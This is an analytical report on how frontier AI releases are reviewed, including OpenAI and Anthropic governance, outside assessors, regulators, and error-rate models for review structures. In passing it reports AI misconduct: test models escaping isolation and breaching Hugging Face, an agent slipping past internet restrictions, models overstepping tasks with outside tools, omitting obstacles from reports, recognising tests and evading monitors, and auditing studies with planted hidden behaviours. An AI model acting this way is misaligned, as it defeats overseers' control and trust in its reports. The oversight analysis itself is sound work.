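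When a model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report. It covers the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, how well they work and how much risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited release. Under the framework, the group must keep its requests as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still addressing the risk, so it has to consider the possibility of wrongly holding a release as well as wrongly approving one.

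The group therefore judges some models twice, but the two judgments are not independent. The same people make both, and they base the second partly on the capability level they settled on in the first. If they underestimated what the model can do, they are likely to accept safeguards that are too weak.

### Who has the last word at OpenAI

The Safety Advisory Group can't block a release. It sends all its recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. It can also decide without the group, which explicitly has no power to "filibuster".

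The chair makes any final decision for the group instead of putting it to a vote, so the group delivers one verdict however many members it has. Leadership appoints the chair and the members, who serve one-year terms that leadership can renew. Members may be reluctant to object when the person who decides on the release also decides whether they stay, although nothing published shows that this has happened.

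OpenAI's reviewers send their recommendations to release or hold to the company's leadership, which can reverse either. Leaders of the US Food and Drug Administration can also overrule their reviewers' objections.

The board's Safety and Security Committee is above leadership and can examine decisions and demand reports. The board itself can reverse a decision or order a different course. It can therefore block a release, but the framework doesn't require it to approve each one. Leadership gives the last approval for any release that the committee doesn't examine.

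Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, unless the information is highly sensitive, and they can report suspected violations of the framework. The summary gives people who did not take part in the review a chance to notice a mistake, but only if someone asks for it.

### Critical capabilities and a framework under revision

OpenAI wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which exists alongside the *Preparedness Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The newer document sets a much lower bar for harm, covering risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It also adds two kinds of risk, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. OpenAI states that it does not deploy a model with an unacceptable level of remaining risk unless it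 adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough. It also records why it accepts the remaining risk and what could invalidate that reasoning.

The document changes little about who decides. It refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of sign-off, but gives the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the company's European subsidiary, oversight of risk for EU purposes. Pre-release review plays a smaller part for harmful manipulation than for the other risks. OpenAI is still working out how to assess that risk and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing before release.

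In early August 2026, OpenAI slowed work on a model called Astra because of its ability to carry out cyberattacks, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. After gathering more evidence and running further tests, the company announced on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold in its *Preparedness Framework*. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. On 3 September, OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes.

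This sequence matches the written procedure fairly well. Early results raised a concern, further tests confirmed it, and the company added safeguards before release. But the 2025 framework did not define the safeguards a Critical model needs. It required OpenAI to halt development until it had worked them out, and OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached that level. In August it was still rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI therefore had to decide what counted as safe enough while a particular model's release depended on the decision. That creates pressure to set a lenient standard, as well as pressure on the reviewers, because a stricter standard would have meant a longer delay.

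The rewriting kept the main categories. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still has chapters on all three tracked capabilities and reports tests for the High and Critical levels.

### Reviews before each stage

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This happened before the models' release, so a review just before launch could not have prevented it. OpenAI now requires an earlier review as well. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages: research in isolated environments, use by employees for practical work, and availability to outside users. A model must pass a safety review to move to the next stage.

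日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes OpenAI's reviews in more detail. Before employees can use a model outside the isolated environment, OpenAI tests its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and how easily monitoring systems can spot bad behaviour. Some tests check for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions. Others replay records of employees' coding sessions to see how the new model would have acted. Before releasing a model outside the company, OpenAI runs more tests, including automated attacks, and publishes the results. Outside testers also test its most capable models.

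These reviews are the closest thing to two-stage review in OpenAI's procedures, because a model must pass both before it reaches the public. Before outside release, OpenAI also goes back over the alerts that its monitoring systems raised while employees used the model, which gives the second review evidence that the first lacked. A later review with this kind of evidence could have caught what Anthropic's early check on Claude Mythos Preview missed.

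OpenAI is less clear about who carries out the reviews. It writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so the same team could approve a model at both stages. The second review would then be less independent than the diagram of stages suggests. The two reviews also cover different users. A model that is acceptable for trained employees under constant monitoring might not be acceptable for millions of strangers, so passing the first review is fairly weak evidence that it should pass the second.

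OpenAI wants these decisions to rest on safety cases, structured arguments backed by evidence that a risk is acceptably low. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because new abilities are harder to predict than the behaviour of an aircraft. A safety case would give a second reviewer an explicit argument to challenge, though a reviewer who sees only the finished argument can still miss what its writers left out.

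### Why OpenAI held GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI announced the hold on GPT-6.1 Astra on the day it published those guidelines. It cited the model's behaviour and did not attribute the decision to a new capability threshold. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra and more likely to overstep its task, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

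In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain of OpenAI described a trade-off between staying within the limits users set and not giving up as soon as a task gets difficult. Dishonesty and overstepping can also matter under the *Preparedness Framework*, where one way to argue that a very capable model won't cause severe harm by itself is to show that it follows instructions and rarely deceives people. These test results would weaken that argument.

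The hold probably did less harm than most. Customers missed an upgrade but still had GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released less than a month earlier. The company also hoped to train later models from the same base. Seven weeks after the hold, it published the system card for GPT-6.2, which includes a section on what it calls "blocker deception". A false hold does less harm when customers have a good substitute, which raises the cost ratio and makes a stricter decision easier to justify.

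Researchers raised the concerns during internal testing, but OpenAI hasn't said publicly which step of the procedure led to the hold. The Safety Advisory Group may have recommended it, or leadership may have acted on the researchers' results directly. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called the decision part of the normal course of business. The case is good evidence that OpenAI will hold a model after bad internal results, even with a launch planned for the following month, but it doesn't show that a second reviewer caught something the first had missed.

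### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's main document is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the version in force in 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on a model that needed stronger safeguards. If they decided to go ahead, they had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before acting. The Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, elects some of the directors, so it could influence a release indirectly through the board but could not veto it.

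Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026. Axios reports that it withdrew an earlier commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them. The revised policy relies on Risk Reports, which assess the risks from the company's models every few months, and calls for outside review of those reports in some circumstances. These reports can show that an earlier approval was a mistake, but they can provide a second check on every release only if the company waits for the next report before each launch.

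The 24-hour check on Claude Mythos Preview, by contrast, covered one model and came before its wide internal use, so it worked as a gate, much like OpenAI's review before employees can use a model.

### Outside assessors inside the companies

Anthropic also promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. In October 2026 it gave this access to six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Altman had made a similar promise in September. That month, OpenAI planned for several outside evaluations to run in parallel, some for weeks or months, as Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* reported.

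OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research is studying whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR is assessing alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce is looking for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training, and Goodfire is examining what happens inside models as they learn.

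The four assessors work at the same time but answer different questions, and none of them gives a verdict on whether to release a particular model. Their work therefore isn't parallel review in the sense used for the error rates. If Goodfire and Transluce both finish without finding a serious problem, OpenAI can't multiply their error rates as if two reviewers had approved the same release. The arrangement helps in a different way, because assessors with different methods are less likely to overlook the same things.

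How much assessors can find depends on what they can see. Apollo gets training data, records of suspicious behaviour, unreleased models and the computing power to run its own tests, which is much better than reading a summary. But HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR story, quotes a researcher who complains that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

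These limits matter because employees often know which tests nobody ran, and an assessor who can choose only from the records offered may never find out. The limits may also discourage an employee who would speak frankly only in private.

Publication is also limited. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, and readers would know that information is missing, even if they couldn't tell how serious the gap was.

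These assessors' main power is to publish their findings. An unfavorable report would embarrass a company and might lead it to hold back its next model, but an assessor can't force it to.

### Other developers

Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have also published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counts twelve companies that issued one after a 2024 summit in Seoul, and assesses the frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that such policies tend to include timetables for testing, conditions for halting development and some form of internal and external oversight.

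The 2025 versions described the final decision differently. Google DeepMind's allowed the company to release a model that had reached a critical capability level only after an internal governance body found the safety case adequate, so that body could block a release. Microsoft's executive officers or their delegates decided after receiving a recommendation. Meta's leadership could approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Amazon committed not to deploy a model above its critical thresholds without appropriate safeguards. Each of the four companies judged whether it had met its own standard.

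An outside body may eventually have more influence on those standards. thezvi reports in the post on GPT-6.1 that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set one up by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. A common standard would make their decisions easier to compare, whether or not the new body reviews individual models.

### Testing and rules by governments

In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order does not create a licensing requirement, so under the framework the government can only advise. Its concerns can still delay a launch, as they did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series, and it has other legal powers, such as export controls.

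Companies also sometimes tell the government about their own decisions. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay Astra. OpenAI has also agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and it cites this commitment as one reason for bringing in the four assessors.

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models but has no legal power to stop a release. It found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Even without a veto, a government tester can help by running tests the company hasn't thought of, which gives the company extra evidence if it gets the results before launch.

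California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act regulates how companies review their own models but doesn't require a second reviewer from the company, the government or anywhere else. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they review their risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. The state can seek fines from developers that break these rules.

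Companies can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by following a code of practice, under which they give the EU's AI Office a report on each of the most capable models, explaining why they consider the risk acceptable. The code normally calls for independent outside evaluators, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when a company looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. It also separates responsibility for managing risks from responsibility for overseeing and checking that work. The AI Office doesn't approve models in advance, but the AI Act allows the European Commission to restrict or withdraw one that poses a serious risk.

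The EU rules also require companies to revisit old approvals. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to consider every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, and to update a report if it has good reason to think the case for accepting the risk no longer holds. Such reviews can limit the damage from a false approval if the company can still withdraw the model or restrict its use.

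The table shows which bodies can stop a release. The entries for Anthropic's leadership and the Trust reflect the 2025 policy.

| Body | What it reviews | Type of step | Can it stop a release? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Reports on every covered model | Advisory | No, leadership can overrule it |
| OpenAI's leadership | Every covered model | Final decision | Yes |
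| OpenAI's board | Decisions it chooses to examine | Second stage for some releases | Yes, by reversing leadership |
| OpenAI's four outside assessors | Training, safeguards and internal use | Advisory | No |
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Models that need stronger safeguards | Final decision | Yes |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Decisions that leadership shares with it | Advisory | Not directly |
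| METR staff at Anthropic | Internal evidence | Advisory | No |
| US government, voluntary framework | Models that companies submit | Advisory | Not under the framework |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models it can test | Advisory | No |
| European Commission and its AI Office | Companies' reports and compliance | Oversight without prior approval | It can restrict or withdraw a model |

### Time, staff and automation

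Published review periods range from 24 hours, for Anthropic's check on Claude Mythos Preview, to several months, partly because they cover very different kinds of work. Some outside testers get only days. OpenAI spent about four weeks on extra tests and safeguards between slowing Astra and releasing it, but Astra was its first Critical model, and the company hasn't promised the same for others.

Apollo's assessment is at the long end, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. If they work full time, that is about 4,000 hours, compared with a total of 64 hours for two reviewers who have four working days each. Yet even Apollo's team may not have enough time to affect a given launch. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, planned to launch GPT-6.1 in October and published the GPT-6.2 system card on 17 November. At that pace, about three new models would come up for release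 during a four-month assessment. An assessment of that length can improve the company's methods, but it can't be required before every launch unless launches become much less frequent.

OpenAI's 2025 framework gives more frequent releases as a reason for automated tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported that the company wanted automated assessments to keep pace with rapid development, supplemented by in-depth reviews. Every covered model gets the automated tests, while human experts and outside evaluators join when the Safety Advisory Group asks for them or the model is among the most capable. This reserves the scarcest reviewers for selected cases. But a problem the automated tests can't detect may get through without an expert looking for it, and adding more AI reviewers may not help much if they make the same mistakes.

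Automated monitoring also uses computing power. OpenAI's new monitoring adds an overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. People still make the slower decisions. On 20 September, an agent in training used a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to look at the alert 3 minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the run. The incident happened during training, so it isn't direct evidence about release review, but it shows that faster detection shortens only part of the process.

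Most of the figures needed for a comparison with the running example are not public. OpenAI doesn't publish how many people sit on the Safety Advisory Group, how long they spend on a typical report, how often they recommend a hold or how often leadership overrules them. The published procedures also don't include error rates for any reviewer, or the share of models that turn out to be unsafe. OpenAI could release some of these numbers without revealing anything about a particular model. Even a yearly count of recommended holds and overruled recommendations would show whether the group's advice affects leadership's decisions.

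## Choosing a structure for an AI release

An organisation choosing a review structure has to rely on its own estimates of its reviewers' error rates. The running example can guide the choice, but it assumes a steady supply of releases, equal harms, two possible verdicts and no second attempts, none of which holds for real AI releases.

### Few releases and unequal harms

A developer with five major releases a year and a 5% base rate of unsafe releases submits an unsafe one about every four years. An ordinary reviewer working alone would approve an unsafe release every 20 years on average, and two-stage review would approve one every 400 years. No developer can wait that long to learn which structure works better. The base rate is also hard to estimate for a model unlike any earlier one.

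Some failures are never discovered, which makes cautious structures look less useful than they are. In the running example, adding an ordinary reviewer before the senior one is worthwhile when the cost ratio is above about 45. If people discover only half of the unsafe releases that get out, the extra reviewer will seem to prevent half as many as they really do, and the break-even ratio calculated from the organisation's records will be 90. An organisation with a ratio of 60 would then drop a reviewer it should keep.

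A single false-approval rate, *a*, also doesn't distinguish mild harms from severe ones. Suppose that out of every five unsafe releases, four would each be as bad as 10 false holds and one would be as bad as 1,000. A reviewer who misses only the severe one and a reviewer who misses only one of the mild ones both have an *a* of 0.20, but the first reviewer's mistake does a hundred times as much damage. Estimating *a* separately for the worst harms is safer.

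### When a held model comes back

Developers usually change a held model and submit it again. Suppose an unsafe model goes to two ordinary reviewers with vetoes, whose combined false-approval rate is 0.04. If the developer submits it three times without fixing anything, and the reviewers' errors are independent each time, it passes at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 0.04)³ ≈ 0.115

That is almost three times the rate for one attempt. After 17 attempts, the model is more likely than not to have passed. Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, prove a general version of this result for AI systems that revise an answer until a checker accepts it. Any chance of a wrong acceptance at each step, however small, adds up over repeated tries.

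The true figure could be lower or higher than 0.115. It stays at 0.04 if the same reviewers read the same file and always repeat their verdicts. But a developer who learns what the reviewers objected to may remove the visible symptom and leave the danger. If the chance of approval then rises from 0.04 on the first submission to 0.10 on the second and 0.25 on the third, the overall chance that the model is approved is 0.35.

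*Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) shows how much a check can miss when a system retries until an answer passes. Two small language models worked on 72 tasks, and final tests later graded every answer the check had seen. The check had accepted 25 of one model's 64 wrong answers and 11 of the other's 67. It had rejected no correct answers, so measuring only false holds would not have revealed these errors.

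Resubmission helps acceptable models. The two ordinary reviewers hold 19% of them at each attempt, but only 0.7% would be held at all three attempts if the attempts were independent. A false hold then usually delays a release instead of preventing it, which raises the cost ratio and justifies a stricter gate. The false-approval rate at each attempt has to be about 0.0135 to keep the total rate over three attempts at 0.04.

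An organisation should also consider earlier holds when weighing a later approval. A new release starts with odds of 19 to 1 that it is acceptable, and approval by both ordinary reviewers raises them to about 385 to 1. If the pair held the model the first time and the developer fixed nothing, approval at the second attempt leaves the odds at only 76 to 1. After two such holds, approval at the third attempt leaves them at 15 to 1. At a cost ratio of 60, the organisation could release the model after approval at the second attempt but not at the third.

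Real repairs improve these odds. If the developer's changes make half of the unsafe models that were held acceptable, approval at the second attempt gives odds of about 172 to 1. Reviewers therefore need evidence about the repair, such as new tests that the developer didn't use while making it. They can record a new verdict before they see the earlier objections, and whoever makes the decision can then combine that verdict with the objections.

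Cho and Sun built this kind of memory into an automatic gate. It ranks each new answer's score against a collection of wrong answers that scored well, combines the evidence from all attempts, and releases an answer only when the total passes a preset limit. If the collected failures are at least as deceptive as future ones, the chance of ever releasing an answer to a task the system can't reliably solve stays below a chosen level, however many attempts the system makes. Nobody has a comparable collection of unsafe frontier models, but a developer can set one limit for a whole series of attempts.

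After holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI did something close to a resubmission. It planned to find the root cause of the model's reported deceptive behaviour and reward correct behaviour in further training, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. OpenAI then released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported.

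According to its system card, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 is about level with GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, and GPT-6.1 was held partly because of problems with how it described its own work. GPT-6.2 also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test can pass a second review without the original problem being fixed, and it would mislead every reviewer who relies on those tests. These results don't prove that the release was a mistake, because the comparison is with GPT-6, not GPT-6.1.

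### Approving part of a release

An organisation can also approve a model for some users or uses and withhold approval for the rest. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it gave some cybersecurity customers access before other paying customers, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI had said beforehand that only a group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity capabilities at first.

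Suppose a limited release causes a share *s* of the harm of a full release if the model is unsafe, and brings a share *g* of the benefit if it is acceptable. Let *c* be the harm from fully releasing an unsafe model divided by the benefit from fully releasing an acceptable one. Limited release is then better than a hold when the odds that the model is acceptable are above *c* × *s* / *g*. Full release is better than limited release when those odds are above *c* × (1 − *s*) / (1 − *g*).

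If a limited release does a tenth of the harm and brings half of the benefit, these thresholds are *c* / 5 and 1.8*c*. At a cost ratio of 60, the organisation should hold a model if the odds that it is safe are below 12 to 1, limit its release if they are between 12 and 108 to 1, and release it fully if they are higher. When the ordinary reviewer holds and the senior reviewer approves, the odds are 45 to 1. An organisation that could only hold or fully release such a model would hold it, but limited release is better. Adding that option lowers the weighted error total of the running example from 16.8 to 13.5, although the senior reviewer has to read the first reviewer's holds as well as the approvals.

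Partial approval is useful only if it cuts harm by more than it cuts benefit. If a limited release does half the harm and brings half the benefit, both thresholds equal *c*, and the organisation should choose between full release and a hold. Publishing a model's weights leaves almost no room for limits. A model that acts against its users' wishes may also do serious damage with few users. OpenAI added monitoring for all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use by outside customers, but found that the model could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain sabotage tasks. An organisation can therefore easily underestimate *s*.

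A limited release produces evidence for the next decision. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that risk standards call for reassessing the risk after each safeguard is added, until it is acceptable. If the risk never becomes acceptable, the developer should stop the release or recall the model.

### Duplicate reviewers and specialists

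Three reviewers give very different protection depending on whether they all judge the same danger or each judge a different one.

If three ordinary reviewers with vetoes all check whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and their errors are independent, all three miss an unsafe model with probability 0.20³ = 0.008. The reviewers could instead specialize, with one checking biological risk, one checking cyberattacks and one checking whether the model could speed up AI research dangerously. Only the biology reviewer would then check for biological risk, so the false-approval rate for a model that is dangerous only in biology would be 0.20. Treating the three specialists' approvals as three independent checks of the same risk would understate this rate by a factor of 25. Both arrangements wrongly hold an acceptable model with probability 1 − 0.90³ = 0.27, because any of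 the three reviewers can stop it.

Specialists can still be a good choice. Three independent generalists match one specialist with an *a* of 0.20 only if each misses no more than about 58% of biological dangers, and people without the right training are likely to miss the same ones. But a specialist's approval should count only for the risk that person examined. A majority vote among specialists makes no sense, because a cybersecurity expert who approves a release hasn't examined the risk a biologist objects to.

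Some tests of GPT-6.2 came closer to duplicate review. According to thezvi, two outside groups tested its biological capabilities, and one found large improvements over the previous model while the other found both gains and losses. On cyberattacks, the UK's AI Security Institute placed the model at the frontier, but the testing company Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6. A developer with one tester for each risk would have seen no disagreement and might have been too confident in the result. These groups assessed capabilities and didn't vote on the release, so the developer still had to decide how to interpret their disagreement.

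When specialists give separate verdicts, it is also unclear how to judge the model as a whole. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers' frameworks mostly accept or reject risks one at a time and rarely explain how to add them up. They consider it unresolved whether one unacceptable risk should always make the whole model unacceptable. If each specialist has a veto, one unacceptable risk is enough to block the release, but the vetoes won't catch several moderate risks that are dangerous together.

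### Estimating error rates from few releases

Suppose a developer has approved 20 releases and knows of no failures. If a share *f* of its approved releases fail, the chance of 20 without a failure is (1 − *f*)²⁰. This falls to 5% when *f* is about 0.139, so at 95% confidence the failure rate could still be as high as about 14%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) give surgeons a shortcut for this limit, 3 divided by the number of cases. It gives 15% here, although they recommend it for more than 30 cases.

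A clean record is weak evidence of how good the reviewers are. If 5% of proposed releases would fail, a developer that approved everything without review would have a 36% chance of 20 releases without a failure. The chance would be 79% with an ordinary reviewer working alone and 99% with two-stage review. With 95% confidence, 20 clean releases show only that the failure rate among approved releases is below about 14%, or 28% if people discover only half of all failures. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 clean releases, even if every failure is discovered.

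Those 300 releases would also have to go through the same process. *BRIDGE* (2026), which proposes a gate for model updates, calculates a similar limit from the number of accepted updates and the number that turned out to be false improvements. The limit applies to a gate that stays fixed, so a developer that rewrites its procedure after every incident can't simply add the old releases to the new ones. It also describes the gate's overall record, not the risk of one deployment.

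An organisation can get an answer sooner by seeding unsafe cases. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as loyalty to a particular country, and to avoid admitting it. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong. It found the hidden behaviour 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58.0% with its best tool, which used a second model to write varied prompts. Its lowest false-approval rate was therefore 0.42, even with ten guesses. The experiment can't measure a false-hold rate because all 56 models had a planted behaviour, so an organisation also needs to include clean cases.

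The estimate also depends heavily on how the developer plants the problem. With the best tool, the investigator found over 80% of the behaviours in models that had learned them from documents, but it did much worse on models that had learned them from example conversations. A developer that plants problems only through documents would greatly overrate its reviewers.

Sheshadri and colleagues also give an example of methods that miss different problems. Summaries from an automated auditing program lowered the investigator's overall success rate from 35.5% to 30.9%. With the summaries, the investigator identified a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but its successes on another behaviour fell from 60 runs to 37. An organisation that looked only at the averages would have discarded a useful second method.

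Blind re-review of past approvals tests reviewers on real releases. A different reviewer judges the original evidence without knowing the first verdict or what happened later. The choice of reviewer can affect how many objections are raised. In the simulations in *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026), an AI agent that audited its own decisions objected to well under 1% of them, while a separate auditor objected to between 7% and 62%, depending on the policy it was checking.

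Most of the re-reviewer's objections will be false alarms, as the senior reviewer's are in the running example, so each one needs further investigation. Re-reviewing some old holds in the same way would help to estimate *h*. Later incidents are stronger evidence that a release was unsafe, but they are probably most valuable as new seeded cases, because they show what real reviewers have missed.

### An audit or another reviewer

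An organisation with spare reviews can use them to look for past misses or to support an extra reviewer. In *Multi-Agent Screening*, Chang and Zhang (2026) compare these choices for systems in which AI agents screen many items and a costly human expert judges only those the agents forward. They prove that agreement among the agents can't show whether the agents are right.

The worked example is an imaginary conference with 1,000 papers. Three AI reviewers nominate 200, and experts accept 120 of those. No expert has judged the other 800, so the AI reviewers may have found anywhere from 13% to 100% of the acceptable papers.

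The overlap between the reviewers narrows this range. Each of the three nominated 30 accepted papers that neither of the others did, each pair had 6 in common that the third didn't nominate, and all three nominated 12. So among the accepted papers that the third reviewer didn't nominate, the first two each found 30 alone and both found another 6. If they found papers independently of each other, all three reviewers missed about 30 × 30 / 6 = 150 acceptable papers. If papers that one finds are also easier for the other to find, they missed at least 150, and so found at most 44% of the acceptable papers.

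The conference can now buy 200 more expert reviews. If a fourth AI reviewer is interchangeable with the first three, it should add no more than 30 acceptable papers, the average number that each of the three found and the other two missed. An audit of 192 papers chosen at random from the other 800 should find more, at least 36. It would also show how well the system works by estimating the total number missed to within 50 papers at 95% confidence. However, the audit uses almost the whole budget, while adding a fourth reviewer might take far fewer expert reviews because experts would read only its new nominations.

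A developer faces a similar choice when AI monitors scan thousands of test transcripts for dangerous behaviour and people read only the flagged ones. The developer can audit the monitors by having people read random unflagged transcripts, or add another monitor. If dangerous behaviour is fairly common in the unflagged transcripts, reading 200 will reveal it. But even if all 200 are clean, about 1.5% of the rest could still be dangerous, or 150 out of 10,000. If the behaviour is very rare, a monitor that works differently may find more of it than the audit would, and Chang and Zhang's limit on what the next agent can add doesn't apply to a new kind of agent. The audit should usually come first, because it shows whether the existing monitors miss a lot of dangerous behaviour.

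An audit that measures misses has to be random, but checking the riskiest cases first finds problems faster. In *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias*, checking the riskiest cases first raised audit coverage from 65.6% to 91.7% without extra capacity. An organisation can split its time between random and risk-first checks, as long as it estimates the miss rate only from the random ones.

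### A decision table

The table uses the running example's reviewers wherever it gives numbers.

| Factor | When it is low | When it is high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy gap between reviewers | Use two in parallel if they have different blind spots; otherwise split the releases between them | Put the more accurate reviewer second |
| Senior time | Send the senior reviewer doubtful cases or disagreements | Send every approval, if the cost ratio justifies requiring two |
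| Base rate | At 1%, require both approvals only above a cost ratio of about 235 | At 20%, require both above about 9.5 |
| Cost ratio, at a base rate of 5% | Below 4.5, accept either approval; from there to 45, follow the senior reviewer | Above 45, require both; above about 1,625, hold |
| Independence | Give the second reviewer different evidence before adding more people | Count each approval as separate evidence |

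The organisation should first use the base rate and cost ratio to decide how many approvals a release needs. If the release needs two approvals and the senior reviewer has no time, the organisation should move the launch date or find another reviewer. If the date is fixed and both reviewers are available, parallel review gives each of them more time than two-stage review would.

Suppose 1% of minor updates that the developer can withdraw within hours are unsafe, and releasing an unsafe update counts as 20 times as bad as holding a safe one. Per hundred updates, the weighted error total is 20 with no review, 13.9 with an ordinary reviewer, and 14.6 if both an ordinary and a senior reviewer must approve. If the senior reviewer sees only the updates the ordinary reviewer holds, and can overturn those holds, the total falls to 5.3. That is slightly better than the 5.95 from having the senior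 reviewer judge every update alone, and it requires only about 11 senior reviews per hundred updates.

Suppose models with new dangerous capabilities have a base rate of 20% and a cost ratio of 200. Holding every such model would cost 80 per hundred, and relying on the senior reviewer alone would cost 204. Two-stage review would cost 51.6 if the reviewers make independent mistakes, but 146 with the correlation of 0.6 used earlier, which is worse than holding everything. The case for a full release therefore depends on an assumption of independence that the developer probably can't verify before launch.

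The case for a limited release depends less on the assumption that reviewers' mistakes are independent. After two approvals, the odds that the model is acceptable are 342 to 1 if mistakes are independent and about 103 to 1 if they are correlated. If a limited release again does a tenth of the harm of a full release and brings half of the benefit, it is the best choice at any odds between 40 and 360 to 1, a range that includes both figures. OpenAI's staged launch of GPT-6 Astra fits this pattern, although the company has published no odds or ratio of harm to benefit.

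### A mixed design and the objection to it

These two cases favour different structures, so a developer that makes both kinds of release should use both. One ordinary reviewer can approve minor updates, while a senior reviewer examines the updates that are held and a random sample of the approvals is audited. A model with new dangerous capabilities should have a specialist for each risk and a second, independent specialist for the most serious one. The two specialists on that risk can work in parallel, each running their own tests and holding a veto. A senior reviewer then examines the raw evidence and can approve a limited release, which the developer widens only after another review.

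Making sure the second specialist is independent takes some effort. Ziosi and colleagues describe nominally external audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes block publication of bad results. Proposed remedies include pooled funding and rotating assessors among developers from a regulator's list.

The design also depends on sorting releases correctly. The process for minor updates has a false-approval rate of 0.24, so if 1 in 20 dangerous models goes through it, the overall false-approval rate for dangerous models rises from 0.01 to about 0.02. Someone other than the team that wants to launch should decide which process applies.

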